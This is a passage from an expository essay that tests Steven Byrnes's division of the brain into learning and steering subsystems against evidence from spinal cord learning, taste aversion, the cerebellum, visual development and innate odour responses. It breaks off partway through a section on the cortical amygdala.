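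Disconnecting the cortex and amygdala would not settle whether the VMHvl itself learns, because the VMHvl might then no longer receive the scent it was supposed to learn. The experimenters would have to leave those regions able to transmit signals while preventing their synapses from changing, and then introduce a new aggressor. If the mouse learned to avoid that one too, Byrnes would have to accept that the hypothalamus contains a small learning system. If it didn't, but a mouse with plasticity blocked only in the VMHvl did, the hypothalamus would provide the training signal, and the memory of which mice are aggressors would be stored elsewhere.

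## Do the brainstem, spinal cord and cerebellum learn without the cortex?

Experimenters can't easily cut the hypothalamus off from the cortex and amygdala and keep the behaviour they want to study, but they can more easily isolate part of the spinal cord. After a complete cut across the upper back, the cord below the cut still senses and moves the hind legs. It gets no nerve signals from the brain, so it must do any learning without the cortex. Byrnes's division concerns the brain and doesn't depend on the cord, but the cord does show how much a small circuit, laid out largely by the genome, can learn without a cortex.

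### A leg that learns to stay up

*Two inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall of spinal sensorimotor adaptation* (Lavaud, Bichara and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment on pairs of mice whose spinal cords received no input from the brain and whose hind legs dangled freely. Whenever the trained mouse's leg drooped too far, both mice received an unpleasant electrical stimulus. The control mouse's own posture had no effect on when it was stimulated.

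RIKEN, the Japanese institute where the study's leader works, reports in *Brainless memory makes the spinal cord smarter than previously thought* that within ten minutes the trained mice were holding their legs up and avoiding the stimulus, while the controls were not. The next day the researchers swapped the two groups' roles. The trained mice still kept their legs up, although their posture no longer affected whether they received the stimulus.

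The team then repeated the test in six strains of mice, each with a different set of spinal neurons disabled. Cells near the back of the cord that express the gene *Ptf1a* were necessary for learning but not for remembering. *Two distinct inhibitory neuronal classes govern acquisition and recall* (Bichara 2024) reports that these cells stay unusually active during training and adjust the incoming signals so that the relevant ones stand out. Remembering depended on cells nearer the belly that express *En1*. When the researchers silenced these cells the day after training, the cord behaved as though it had never learned, and when they excited them, the leg reached the safe position 80 percent faster. The *En1* cells may store the memory or may only be needed to act on it.

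The teaching signal here is the shock, which arrives only when the leg is in a particular position. The cord learns something like how high to hold the leg, and one adjustable number could record that.

Other experiments suggest a somewhat larger capacity. *Updating perspectives on spinal cord function* (Grau, Hudson and colleagues, 2024) reviews five decades of them. In rats with severed spinal cords, a weak shock to one leg nerve makes the leg bend more if it has regularly come just before a strong shock to another nerve. The effect doesn't appear if the order is reversed, and it fades if the weak shock keeps coming alone. The cord also learns less about a cue that it has already received many times without consequence, or one that arrives with a more noticeable cue. Psychologists usually explain both effects in intact animals by attention. In a related experiment, the cord responded differently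 to a cue that predicted a tail shock than to an equally frequent cue that did not.

So the cord can distinguish at least two cues, which a single setting could not do. But Grau and colleagues describe its learning as "highly prepared". The weak shock already bent the leg slightly before training, and training strengthened that response. They see no sharp break between cord and brain, since much of what psychologists call learning in whole animals also builds on existing tendencies. The two do differ, however, in the range of things they can learn. As far as these experiments show, the cord adjusts links between particular parts of the body and particular muscles, and the body limits the number of these links. A bigger cord would help an animal with more skin or more muscles, but probably not one with the same body and more varied experiences.

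Some of the cord's other changes are plainly single settings. After a rat receives six minutes of shocks that don't depend on its leg position, its cord fails to learn the leg task a day later, even if the shocks went to the other leg or the tail. Likewise, when cats with severed cords recover the ability to step after weeks on a treadmill, Grau and colleagues presume that the training reawakens a dormant circuit rather than teaching the cord to walk.

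Part of a spinal memory may be in the muscle rather than the cord. Rats that had practised the leg task for 30 minutes kept the leg bent after researchers cut the nerve to the muscle, and even after removal of the stretch of cord needed to learn the task. Curare, a drug that blocks the chemical signal from nerve to muscle, ended the response. Training had apparently made the muscle more sensitive to that signal, and this change accounted for much of the lasting response.

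The opposite separation occurs with the H-reflex, an electrically triggered version of the knee jerk. *Operant conditioning of spinal reflexes* (Thompson and Wolpaw, 2014) describes experiments that reward an animal or a person whenever this reflex is larger, or smaller, than a chosen size. Rats complete thousands of trials a day for 50 days. In the 75 to 80 percent that succeed, the reflex ends at about 175 percent of its original size when larger reflexes are rewarded and about 55 percent when smaller ones are. The change persists for at least several days after the cord loses all input from the brain. But rats can't acquire it without the sensorimotor cortex and the tract that connects it to the cord, and without continuing support from the cortex, the change in the cord lasts only five to ten days. According to *Metaplasticity and behavior*, the brain learns in this case and the cord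 stores the consequence. A memory in a lower structure is therefore not enough to show that the structure learned it.

### Learning which food caused an illness

Byrnes once suggested a possible exception to his scheme, conditioned taste aversion. An animal that falls ill after eating an unfamiliar food avoids that food afterwards, even if it ate the food only once and the illness came hours later. The set of flavours it can learn to avoid is open-ended, because evolution could not have listed every flavour that would ever accompany a poison. Byrnes didn't know where the brain stores these aversions. He guessed the brainstem or hypothalamus, and said he would be surprised if it were the telencephalon. If he had been right, the steering subsystem would contain a real learning algorithm.

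Grill and Norgren (1978) had already found evidence against learning in the brainstem. In *Chronically decerebrate rats demonstrate satiation but not bait shyness*, they studied rats whose brainstems they had disconnected from the forebrain. These rats swallowed some tastes and rejected others with the same mouth movements as intact rats. When hungry, they accepted a taste that they had rejected when full. But they went on swallowing a new taste even after the researchers repeatedly followed it with lithium chloride, which causes nausea. The brainstem could apply its rules and adjust them for hunger, as Byrnes would expect, but it couldn't learn to reject a new taste. Since the hypothalamus belongs to the forebrain, this result doesn't test his guess about the hypothalamus.

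Zimmerman, Bolkan and colleagues (2025), in *A neural mechanism for learning from delayed postingestive feedback*, gave mice sweetened grape Kool-Aid and injected them with lithium chloride 30 minutes later. Mice that had never tasted the drink before developed a strong aversion to it. Mice that had drunk it safely on four earlier days still preferred it to water. The researchers then mapped recently active neurons across the whole brain, about 260,000 per mouse, during drinking, illness and the later memory test. Only a network in the amygdala responded more to the new flavour than to the familiar one at all three stages. The difference was clearest in the central amygdala.

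A group of neurons in the brainstem's parabrachial nucleus responds to nausea and sends signals to the central amygdala. Switching these neurons on with light half an hour after a new drink created an aversion to it without any poison. Suppressing their connection to the central amygdala during real illness weakened the learning but didn't abolish it, so other pathways must contribute.

A nausea signal that arrives half an hour after a taste has gone must somehow affect the right flavour. The amygdala's flavour cells might stay active the whole time, or the illness might reactivate them or activate a different group of cells that later joins the memory. Zimmerman and colleagues tracked individual neurons to test these possibilities. About 34 percent of cells in the central amygdala responded to the new flavour and 11 percent to water. Nearly all of them became less active after drinking stopped.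 When the researchers stimulated the nausea neurons, the flavour cells fired again in time with each burst of stimulation, while the water cells hardly responded. The flavour cells that received the strongest nausea input also responded more strongly when the mouse next tasted the drink.

Something must keep the flavour cells marked while they are quiet. Researchers in machine learning call such a mark an eligibility trace. Suppose that a taste leaves a trace of size 1 in each cell that responds to it, and that the trace decays with a time constant τ. If illness of strength M arrives after a delay t, the change in that cell's response might be

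Δw = η · M · e^(−t/τ)

where η sets the speed of learning. With an invented time constant of one hour, about 61 percent of the trace would remain after 30 minutes and 5 percent after three hours. A cell that had not responded to the taste would have no trace, so the same illness would leave it unchanged.

Two chemicals could underlie the trace. Zimmerman and colleagues found that a new flavour, but not a familiar one, strongly raises the activity of protein kinase A, an enzyme that can lead to lasting changes in how easily a cell fires. The rise lasts only tens of seconds, so those lasting changes would have to bridge the delay before illness. Fleming, Pauli and colleagues (2026), in *A cholinergic eligibility trace facilitates amygdala plasticity in flavour avoidance learning*, propose acetylcholine. Parabrachial neurons release acetylcholine in the central amygdala when a mouse drinks something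 new and again when the mouse later feels ill. In brain slices, it made amygdala cells more responsive to excitatory input for long enough to bridge that delay. Without acetylcholine signalling to the central amygdala, key signs of learning there did not appear. The two mechanisms could well work together.

The amygdala may not be the only place where taste aversions are stored. *Extensive Lesions in Rat Insular Cortex Significantly Disrupt Taste Sensitivity* summarises earlier studies in which damage to the taste area of the cortex almost eliminated an aversion that a rat had already learned, and often, but not always, prevented new ones. Zimmerman and colleagues suggest that the amygdala forms an initial memory, which the cortex then refines. They leave open how the brain links the illness to one flavour if the animal has tasted several new ones.

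Which of the two holds more of the memory matters little for Byrnes's theory. Both are on the learning side, since anatomists usually group the central amygdala with the striatum. His guess about the location now looks wrong, but that helps his theory, because the brainstem detects the nausea and provides the teaching signal, while a learning structure associates the nausea with an arbitrary flavour.

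### How the cerebellum learns from errors

Disconnecting the forebrain prevents taste aversion, but some learning about arbitrary cues survives without the cortex. If a tone regularly comes just before a puff of air to the eye, an animal learns to blink at the tone. Animals that have lost the entire telencephalon can still learn this, as *A Longer Interstimulus Interval Yields Better Learning in Adults and Young Adolescents* recounts, but removing only the cerebellum eliminates the learned blink. A light works as well as a tone, so evolution can't have fixed the cue in advance.

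Most researchers conclude that the cerebellum stores the memory of a conditioned blink. Parras, Leal-Campanario and colleagues (2022), in *Functional properties of eyelid conditioned responses and involved brain centers*, object that many other areas take part, including the hippocampus and motor cortex. Their objection concerns where an intact animal keeps the memory, but an animal with no hippocampus or motor cortex can still learn the conditioned blink.

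Two kinds of input make this learning possible. Mossy fibres carry information about what is happening to the granule cells, whose axons, the parallel fibres, connect to Purkinje cells. These are the only output of the cerebellar cortex. The other input is the climbing fibre, which comes from the inferior olive, a nucleus in the brainstem, and wraps around the Purkinje cell. In the textbook theory, the climbing fibre fires when something has gone wrong and weakens whichever parallel-fibre synapses were active shortly before. If wᵢ is the strength of synapse i, xᵢ its activity, E the error signal and d the delay before the error arrives, then

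Δwᵢ = −η · xᵢ(t − d) · E(t)

In the blink experiment, the air puff acts as the error signal. It weakens the synapses that the tone activated, so the Purkinje cell fires less at the next tone. Purkinje cells inhibit the cells they connect to, so when they fire less, those cells can trigger the blink.

Experience even determines which delay between signals changes synapses in the cerebellum. In the Simons Foundation's *How the Cerebellum Learns to Learn*, Jennifer Raymond of Stanford University explains that in the part of the cerebellum that controls the eyes, synapses change when the climbing fibre fires 120 milliseconds after the parallel fibres, but not at shorter or longer intervals. This is how long it takes for an eye-movement error to be detected and signalled back to the cerebellum. Animals raised in darkness never receive these error signals, and their timing rule is completely different.

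Raymond also finds that weakened synapses can't account for all of the learning. Spacing the training stimuli two seconds apart instead of one is enough to recruit a different mechanism. Ito (2013), in *Error detection and representation in the olivo-cerebellar system*, discusses three strains of mutant mice that learned normally even though the synapses in slices of their brains failed to weaken. Ito, who helped to develop the textbook theory, replies that the synapses might still weaken in the living animal, because slices are so artificial.

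Byrnes's argument doesn't depend on how this dispute is resolved. The cerebellum passes his tests for real learning because each Purkinje cell has a separately adjustable connection with each of its parallel fibres, and more granule cells would let the cerebellum distinguish more situations. But these experiments don't show whether the cerebellum starts out useless.

### Eye reflexes and the brainstem's own memory

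When the head turns, a reflex turns the eyes the other way to keep the image steady. If a person puts on magnifying glasses, the reflex is too weak and the image slips across the retina. The inferior olive sends this slip as a teaching signal to the flocculus, a small lobe of the cerebellum, and the reflex grows stronger until the slip shrinks.

An adjustment that develops within an hour depends on the flocculus, but one that develops over a week depends on the vestibular nuclei, which are in the brainstem. *Distribution and Structure of Synapses on Medial Vestibular Nuclear Neurons* puts the division at about 24 hours. Ito describes a related reflex, in which the eyes follow a moving scene. Its long-term adjustment remained even after local anaesthetic was injected into the flocculus. The brainstem therefore holds this memory. But the flocculus has to change before the vestibular nuclei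 do, which suggests that the cerebellum learns and the brainstem stores the result, much as the spinal cord does with the H-reflex.

Brainstem synapses can also change quickly. In *Plasticity within excitatory and inhibitory pathways of the vestibulo-spinal circuitry*, Mitchell, Della Santina and Cullen (2017) stimulated the balance nerve of macaques in natural patterns. The nerve's synapses in the brainstem weakened within minutes, and a compensating reflex stayed weaker for up to eight hours.

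These reflexes can store little information. Ito counts 14 component reflexes in the response to head movement, connecting ten balance organs to twelve eye muscles. Even if every organ had an adjustable link to every muscle, there would be only 120 links. Fast and slow movements might need separate settings, which would multiply the number, but they would all still control how far the eyes turn.

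The superior colliculus has a different role when the eyes jump to a target. If experimenters move the target from 15 degrees to 10 or 20 while the eyes are moving, the eyes land in the wrong place and need a correction. After many repetitions, they reach the new position in one jump. In Ito's account, the colliculus supplies the target's position before and after the jump, which gives rise to the error, and the cerebellum learns from that error. Damage to the relevant part of the cerebellum permanently abolishes the adjustment. In monkeys, weak stimulation of the pathway from the colliculus about 200 milliseconds after each jump changed later jumps just as real errors do.

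The colliculus may itself learn to align its maps of sight and sound. A natural teaching signal would be the mismatch between where an animal sees something and where it hears it, though Byrnes has said he is unsure what the colliculus treats as correct. His estimate of eight adjustable numbers assumes that each map stretches or shifts as a whole. If patches could shift independently, there might be hundreds, but each would still only help to match a sound with a place.

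### Can anatomy refute a division by function?

The cerebellum belongs to the hindbrain, along with the pons and medulla, but *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems* separates it from them because Byrnes sorts structures by whether they learn from scratch. By that rule, no experiment could find learning from scratch in the steering subsystem, because if a nucleus in the hypothalamus turned out to learn that way, Byrnes could move it to the learning subsystem.

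The theory can still be wrong about which subsystem a structure belongs to, and about whether whole structures belong to either. Learning circuits and fixed circuits could have been mixed together throughout the brainstem. The two subsystems would then still differ in function, but they would not have separate locations, and it would be pointless to look in the hypothalamus and brainstem for the source of human drives.

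The vestibular nuclei come closest to mixing the two subsystems in one structure. Ito treats each patch of cerebellar cortex and the nucleus it controls as one learning unit, and for the flocculus that nucleus is in the brainstem. Byrnes could reasonably count those brainstem cells as the cerebellum's output stage, since Ito grouped them with the cerebellum for reasons independent of Byrnes's theory. But the boundary between the subsystems would then run through a brainstem nucleus. One such case does little damage to the theory, but its anatomical half would fail if defenders had to redraw the boundary inside many nuclei.

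Such retreats would be harder if the division rested on a property that researchers can measure without knowing what a region learns, and cell variety is the best candidate so far. In Chen and Macosko's counts, the cerebellum is more like the cortex and striatum than like its neighbours in the hindbrain, which supports Byrnes's decision to separate it from those neighbours. Researchers could test cell variety by using it alone to predict which brainstem nuclei can store arbitrary associations, and only then training the animals. If nuclei with highly varied cells learned as freely as the cerebellum does, cell variety would no longer be a reason to believe in two subsystems.

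## Is any of the cortex wired before experience?

Researchers have found orderly activity in the cortex and hippocampus of animals that have never seen or explored anything. Whether this counts against Byrnes's claim that the cortex starts out useless depends on where the order comes from.

Some of the cortex's early organisation comes from the wiring plan, which determines which regions connect and keeps neighbouring cells in one region linked to neighbouring cells in the next. Some comes from self-generated activity, which the developing brain produces without outside stimulus and which can train synapses much as real sights and sounds do. Byrnes accepts both. Only built-in content would count against his theory, meaning particular synapses that let the cortex recognise or do something useful before any activity had trained them. For example, a patch of cortex might be able to recognise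 a face from the start.

### Cells that respond to edges before the eyes open

Many cells in the primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to receive signals from the eyes, respond best to an edge at a particular angle. Kittens open their eyes about a week after birth and ferrets after about a month, and in both species many cells already have this orientation selectivity by then. Some light gets through closed eyelids, but according to *Does experience provide a permissive or instructive influence*, ferrets develop the selectivity even if they live in darkness from before the age at which that light could affect their cortex.

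They may still need practice of a kind. Before the eyes work, waves of activity sweep across the retina. A row of neighbouring cells at the front of a wave fires together, much as it would if a real edge crossed the eye. Suppose that a synapse grows stronger when the cells on both sides of it are active at once:

Δwᵢ = η · xᵢ · y

Here wᵢ is the strength of synapse i, xᵢ the activity of its input, y the activity of the cortical cell and η the speed of learning. Inputs that lie in a row tend to fire together, so they drive the cell together and their synapses strengthen together. If something limits the total strength of the cell's synapses, those from inputs outside the row weaken, and the cell comes to respond most strongly to edges at the row's angle. The genome would then have supplied the training data, and the cortex would have learned from it. Byrnes suggests that the waves could serve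 as fake sensory data.

Experiments partly support this account. When researchers block both spontaneous activity and responses to light, the adult orientation map does not form properly, although *Development and organization of the retinal orientation selectivity map* describes the evidence about activity as conflicting. *The Wiring of Developing Sensory Circuits* describes a drug that made the waves more frequent in ferrets aged 15 to 25 days and also sped up the normal refinement of visual cells in the thalamus. The cortex also contributes to the map. *Interneuron and glial mechanisms underlying V1 orientation map dynamics*, a 2026 review, reports that early activity in ferret cortex partly predicts the adult map and withstands a temporary loss of input from the eyes or thalamus. The wiring plan and self-generated activity together seem to produce the map without needing built-in content.

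The early map is also unfinished. In ferrets, inhibitory cells become selective only after the eyes open, according to *Development of visual response selectivity in cortical GABAergic interneurons*. Kittens that cannot see for their first three weeks still develop normal maps, but *The what and why of perceptual asymmetries in the visual domain* notes that the maps degrade if the deprivation lasts longer.

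Direction selectivity, a preference for edges that move one way and not the other, is a harder case. Ferrets lack it when their eyes open. *An early phase of instructive plasticity* describes an experiment in which researchers showed young ferrets scrambled motion for several hours. In ferrets with no visual experience, cells became selective for the scrambled patterns. In ferrets that had been seeing for one to ten days, the same patterns only increased the normal preference for direction. The inexperienced cortex therefore learned the patterns it was shown, as Byrnes would predict. In the ferrets that had already been seeing, vision only allowed a change whose outcome was already settled. Earlier activity or the genome could have settled it, and the experiment does not show which.

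### A compass with no fixed north

Each head-direction cell fires when the animal faces a particular direction. Tan, Bassett and colleagues (2015), in *The Development of the Head Direction System before Eye Opening*, recorded 2,174 cells in rat pups aged 12 to 20 days. The cells were in the thalamus and the presubiculum, which belongs to the same group of structures as the hippocampus. On day 12, some cells already fired mainly when the pup faced a particular direction, three days before the pups typically opened their eyes.

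These cells were an unreliable guide to direction, because their preferred directions were somewhat stable within a session but not from one session to the next. On the day the eyes opened, the proportion of head-direction cells rose from 22 to 48 percent in the thalamus and from 17 to 28 percent in the presubiculum.

The younger pups were blind, but they could smell their surroundings and had begun to feel them with their whiskers. *Self-Organized Attractor Dynamics in the Developing Head Direction Circuit* reports that in a smaller box, 13-day-old pups had as high a proportion of head-direction cells as older ones. The relation between the cells seems to come first. *A self-organizing developmental framework for the head direction ring attractor* (2026) explains that before the eyes open, the cells already keep their order relative to one another, while the direction each one represents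 drifts.

The usual model of this is a ring. If θᵢ is the preferred direction of cell i, the strength of the connection between cells i and j is

wᵢⱼ = f(θᵢ − θⱼ)

where f is positive for similar directions and negative for very different ones. Activity gathers in one part of the ring and moves round it as the head turns. A thousand such cells would have about a million connections, but the single curve f describes them all. The ring builds in the fact that directions form a circle, and it holds no information about any particular place, so it belongs to the wiring plan.

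The hippocampus is more likely to hold content, because its place cells fire at particular locations. *The development of spatial behaviour and the hippocampal neural representation of space* reports that place cells appear later than head-direction cells. But *Protosequences in brain organoids model intrinsic brain states* cites evidence that in the third week after birth, the rodent hippocampus already fires in sequences like those it will later produce as the animal runs along a track. More experience that week does not improve the sequences.

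The neuroscientist György Buzsáki compares such ready-made patterns to a dictionary of nonsense words, which gain meaning when experience matches them to events. Byrnes has no objection to this and likens it to the lottery ticket hypothesis in machine learning, which holds that a large random network contains, by chance, smaller networks that already suit the task. A sequence that exists before the animal has seen a track can't record what is on it, and the animal still has to learn which sequence goes with which route.

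Van der Molen and colleagues studied brain organoids, which are small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. Organoids have no eyes, ears or body, so they can't have had any sensory experience. In eight human organoids, activity came in bursts of a few hundred milliseconds. On average, 28 percent of the cells fired at least twice in every burst, and these cells fired in a consistent order. When the researchers blocked excitatory signals between cells, the sequences disappeared. Mouse organoids and slices of cortex from newborn mice produced similar sequences. Cells that researchers had separated and grown in a flat layer did not, so the order probably depends on how the tissue assembles itself.

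In their published paper (2025), van der Molen and colleagues conclude that an architecture laid down during development constrains the sequences. UC Santa Cruz's press release, *Evidence suggests early developing human brains are preconfigured with instructions* (2025), goes further and describes the sequences as instructions for understanding the world. The data do not support that. The experiment is good evidence that the organoids generate activity on their own, but it is not evidence about what that activity represents, because the organoids had never received a signal from the world and nobody could check whether any sequence corresponded to a sight, a sound or a movement.

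### Monkeys that never saw a face

Face recognition is a better test of whether any of the cortex is wired before experience. In monkeys and humans, certain patches of cortex respond more to faces than to other things, and these patches are in much the same places in every individual. Recognising faces is also very important to primates, so being born with the ability would have been an advantage.

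The general layout of the visual cortex is present very early. Arcaro and Livingstone (2017), in *A hierarchical, retinotopic proto-organization of the primate visual system at birth*, scanned two macaques, aged 10 and 18 days. Most of their visual cortex did not yet respond measurably to pictures, so the researchers looked for regions whose activity rose and fell together while the monkeys rested. Across the 16 visual areas they tested, correlations were strongest between matching areas on the two sides of the brain, and they also followed a map of the visual field. The monkeys already had some days of visual experience, but a map like this requires only that neighbouring cells stay connected to neighbouring cells, so the wiring plan can explain it.

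Face patches take longer, emerging over the first five or six months. Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017), in *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, raised three macaques that saw no faces. The people who fed and played with them wore welding masks, and a curtain hid the other monkeys in the room. By 200 days, the four normally raised controls all had clear face patches, but the deprived monkeys had weak and inconsistent ones or none. The deprived monkeys' areas for hands, bodies and scenes were in the usual places, and their maps of the visual field were normal. They also didn't prefer to look at faces, whereas the controls did even before their face patches emerged.

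The result would be hard to explain with an innate face template, though it comes from only three monkeys. Normal monkeys have no detectable face patches at first, so there is no sign that the deprived monkeys had a template and lost it through disuse, although Arcaro and colleagues allow that experience may maintain face patches instead of creating them. *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology* adds that the deprived monkeys' patches never reached normal strength, even after the monkeys began to see faces, perhaps because a critical period had passed.

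Arcaro and colleagues think the patches form where they do because of how monkeys look at things. A monkey looks straight at a face, so faces mostly stimulate the part of the map that represents the centre of vision, while scenes extend into the periphery. Because monkeys share this map and these looking habits, the patches would form in the same place in each animal.

This can't be the whole explanation in humans. *Visual Experience is not Necessary for the Development of Face Selectivity* reports that people blind from birth have face-selective responses in the usual part of the cortex when they explore 3D-printed faces by touch. They have presumably touched real faces, so this does not show that the selectivity itself is innate. But their looking habits can't have determined where in the cortex it developed, and the most plausible alternative is the cortex's long-range wiring.

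Human infants' brains respond to categories of object by two months of age. Cliona O'Doherty and colleagues scanned 130 infants of that age looking at pictures from 12 categories and could tell from their brain activity which category they were seeing, according to Scimex's *Babies can categorise objects from as young as two months old*. One area that supports the perception of shape showed no sign of the categories yet, according to The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age*. *The cortical scene processing network emerges in infancy* concludes that areas selective for scenes need no more than a few weeks of passive looking to develop. Such studies limit how long any learning could have taken, but they can't show that none happened.

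Finding a face area in an animal that had never seen a face would not settle whether the area was wired before experience. In *The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on pictures with no faces in them. Units that preferred faces still emerged, though they were less specialised than usual, and the network could still tell faces apart. Nothing specific to faces had been built into the network, but what it learned from other objects also worked for faces.

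### When does the cortex start learning?

A commenter on Byrnes's second post doubted that anyone can separate what the cortex starts with from what it learns. The commenter asked whether a brain is "initialised" when the first synapses form, when the surplus ones have gone, at birth or even "after college graduation". Activity changes synapses and adds and removes connections, and the altered circuit produces different activity, so setting up the brain and refining it happen at the same time.

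The critic also asked why evolution would leave the cortex untrained. Edges have been around for as long as eyes, so it would make sense for evolution to provide cells that detect them. Similarly, engineers invented convolutional networks because networks with random weights and no other built-in structure were not very good at recognising images.

Byrnes replied that convolutional networks also learn from scratch. They apply the same small filter at every position in an image. For an image of 100 by 100 pixels, connecting every pixel to every unit in a layer of the same size takes 100 million weights, but a filter of 5 by 5 pixels has only 25. This design biases the network towards local patterns that can appear anywhere in the image. The 25 weights still start out random, and the network has to learn their values. A built-in bias is therefore compatible with Byrnes's theory if it is in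 the design or the learning rule and the initial weights are uninformative.

The critic accepted the logic but noted that the first step of a learning rule could be to set every weight to its adult value. Such a brain would count as learning from scratch without having learned anything. The definition could also require that what the system ends up with depend on the signals it receives. That would exclude this brain, along with any cortex that acquired the same content whatever its early activity. The ferrets that became selective for scrambled motion meet this condition.

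The critic also weakened Byrnes's argument that cells can't use randomly mixed signals until they learn what the mixtures stand for. Neighbouring cells in a cortical map respond to similar things, so a random choice among them gives a fairly predictable result, which evolution could use.

Byrnes reframed the question as whether a program that did every useful thing the cortex does, for the same reasons, might be a learning-from-scratch algorithm. The critic agreed that it might. This claim is weaker than the original because it concerns how someone could build such a learner and leaves open how a real cortex gets its first synapses. It may still be enough for designing AGI.

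### What newborns do without the cortex

Byrnes relies on Blumberg and Adolph (2023), who deny in *Protracted development of motor cortex constrains rich interpretations of infant cognition* that the cortex produces a newborn's behaviour. If it did, that behaviour would be direct evidence that the cortex has built-in content. They warn psychologists not to treat a newborn's glances and head turns as signs of what its cortex can do.

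Liu, Raz and colleagues (2023) reply in *No evidence for discontinuity between infants and adults* that the cortex has a weak influence from the beginning and that this influence gradually grows. In a separate reply, Richard Aslin and colleagues propose that the cortex comes to modulate a lower system that keeps working alongside it. They ask what would make the two systems agree if they developed independently for the first four months.

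Blumberg and Adolph's argument concerns only the output of the cortex. A region could have built-in content long before it could move the eyes. By the time it could move them, the infant would have had months of experience, and it would be hard to tell which content was built in.

Another reader asked Byrnes about people's tendency to match the made-up word "bouba" with rounded shapes and "kiki" with spiky ones, which one study also found in four-month-olds. The reader thought that infants might all start with the same rudimentary processing of sights and sounds. The study is weak evidence for this because it kept 12 infants and excluded 13. Byrnes again pointed out that the infants had had time to learn, and speculated that innate brainstem circuits make both sharp objects and sharp noises unpleasant, which would give every infant the same reason to link them. Testing babies within hours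 of birth would leave little time for learning the link, since a fetus hears sounds but sees no spiky shapes.

The same reader doubted that a brainstem could guide a newborn Virginia opossum, after only 11 to 13 days in the womb, into its mother's pouch and onto one of her 13 teats. Byrnes pointed out that infant rats appear to suckle normally after surgeons remove their cortex (Carter, Witt, Kolb and Whishaw, 1982). To find a teat, an animal might only have to follow a smell and turn at random when blocked. The rat result is stronger evidence than the timing of cortical control, because the rats suckled without a cortex. But, as Byrnes acknowledges, the operation left other learning structures in place, so the result does not show that the brainstem and hypothalamus are sufficient.

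### How much wiring fits in a genome

Some defenders of learning cite the genome's small size in support of their view. On one rough estimate, the synapses of the adult cortex and cerebellum can store about 10¹⁵ bits, while the genome holds about 10⁹, and only a small part of that can affect the brain's wiring. The genome therefore has at most one bit for every million bits of synaptic storage, so it can't specify the strength of each synapse separately.

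Those who think some of the cortex is wired before experience do not claim that the genome lists every connection. It doesn't list the position of every cell in the heart either, but hearts still form reliably. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador, who calls the genome's limited capacity a "genomic bottleneck", argues that compact rules can specify useful wiring. In the ring of head-direction cells, for example, the curve that describes a million connections among a thousand cells could also describe a trillion among a million.

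Even some irregular wiring is consistent with the arithmetic. Identifying one of the human brain's roughly 86 billion neurons takes 37 bits, so specifying the two cells at a synapse and its rough strength might take 80. If a tenth of the genome's capacity were available, it could list 1.25 million synapses individually. Genes don't specify synapses one by one, and 1.25 million is a negligible share of the brain's total, but it might be enough for a crude detector of faces or looming shapes.

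The estimate for synapses is also a capacity, and nobody knows how much of it the brain uses. To fill 10¹⁵ bits by age 30, a person awake for 16 hours a day would have to store about 1.6 million bits every waking second. The true ratio of learned to innate information could be far below a million to one and still be large.

Byrnes's division of the brain could still hold with a few exceptions. One reader suggested that genes might preset some connections in a learning circuit, so that it produced a crude flinch from birth and improved with practice. Byrnes said he would bet against this, but that it would change little of importance, because the circuit would still need training signals and nearly all the information in the adult network would still come from learning.

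His argument depends more on the claim that genes can't determine in advance which cortical cells will represent what, because this is his reason for thinking that innate drives need their own senses. The face patches count somewhat against this claim, even though monkeys have to learn them. They form in such predictable places that a genetically specified connection from one of them to the hypothalamus would usually carry signals about faces. That connection could signal that a face was present, but not whether it belonged to a friend or a rival, because which cells respond to a particular individual would still depend on whom the monkey had met.

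## Do the amygdala and the smell pathways carry innate responses?

A laboratory mouse avoids the smell of a fox even if it has never met one. Its brain must therefore link the smell to avoidance without having learned to. On Byrnes's account, the hypothalamus or brainstem should supply this link. But most smell signals first reach areas that he assigns to the learning subsystem, including parts of the amygdala. If those areas supply the link, they are useful before they have learned anything.

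### One name for several structures

The amygdala consists of about 13 nuclei, or groups of cells, that lie close together but have different origins. The basolateral and cortical nuclei develop mostly from the pallium, the part of the embryonic forebrain that also produces the cortex. The central nucleus comes from the subpallium and resembles the striatum. The medial nucleus contains cells of mixed origin. Lischinsky and colleagues showed in 2017 that some of its inhibitory cells come from the embryo's preoptic area, which anatomists often group with the hypothalamus.

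Byrnes puts most of the amygdala in the learning subsystem, which fits some of its nuclei well. According to the review *Olfactory Evaluation in Alzheimer’s Disease Model Mice*, the basolateral nucleus is essential for associating odours with rewards or punishments but only regulates innate fear, and the central nucleus helps to form memories of unpleasant odours. The medial nucleus, however, has a key role in innate fear, and the cortical nuclei are also hard to place in the learning subsystem.

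### From the nose to the hypothalamus

Researchers usually study fear of foxes with TMT, a chemical in fox secretions. Each smell receptor cell in the nose has one type of receptor. All cells with the same type send their axons to the same few spots, called glomeruli, in the olfactory bulb at the front of the brain. These spots are in much the same place in every mouse. TMT activates a group of glomeruli in the upper rear part of the bulb.

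*Neural Circuitry for Stress Information of Environmental and Internal Odor Worlds* describes mice whose upper bulb lacked its normal input. The mice showed no fear of TMT, but they learned to fear it when experimenters paired it with an injection that made them ill. So they could still smell TMT and had lost only the innate response.

*The smell of fear* traces the next step, from this part of the bulb to the cortical amygdala. The signal then passes to the medial amygdala, which connects to the hypothalamus. The bulb also sends signals to the piriform cortex, the largest smell area of the cortex. *Distinct representations of olfactory information in different cortical centres* (2011) reports that axons from a single glomerulus spread throughout the piriform cortex, which does not preserve the bulb's spatial order. In the cortical amygdala, however, axons from a given glomerulus go to the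 same broad area in every mouse.

Pheromones, chemical signals between animals of the same species, mostly take a shorter route. Singh and Gobrogge (2024), in *Aggression Unleashed*, describe how the vomeronasal organ, a separate sense organ in the nose, detects the scent of another male. It signals to the accessory olfactory bulb, which signals to the medial amygdala, which excites the attack centre in the hypothalamus. Male mice without TRP2, a protein in the cells of the vomeronasal organ, try to mate with other males instead of attacking them.

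### What happens when the cortical amygdala goes quiet

Root, Denny and colleagues (2014), in *The participation of cortical amygdala in innate, odor-driven behavior*, tested whether mice need the cortical amygdala for these responses. They released an odour into one quarter of an arena and measured P, the percentage of time that a mouse spent there. Their score was

PI = (P − 25) / 0.25

so a mouse that ignored the odour would score 0 and one that never entered that quarter would score −100.

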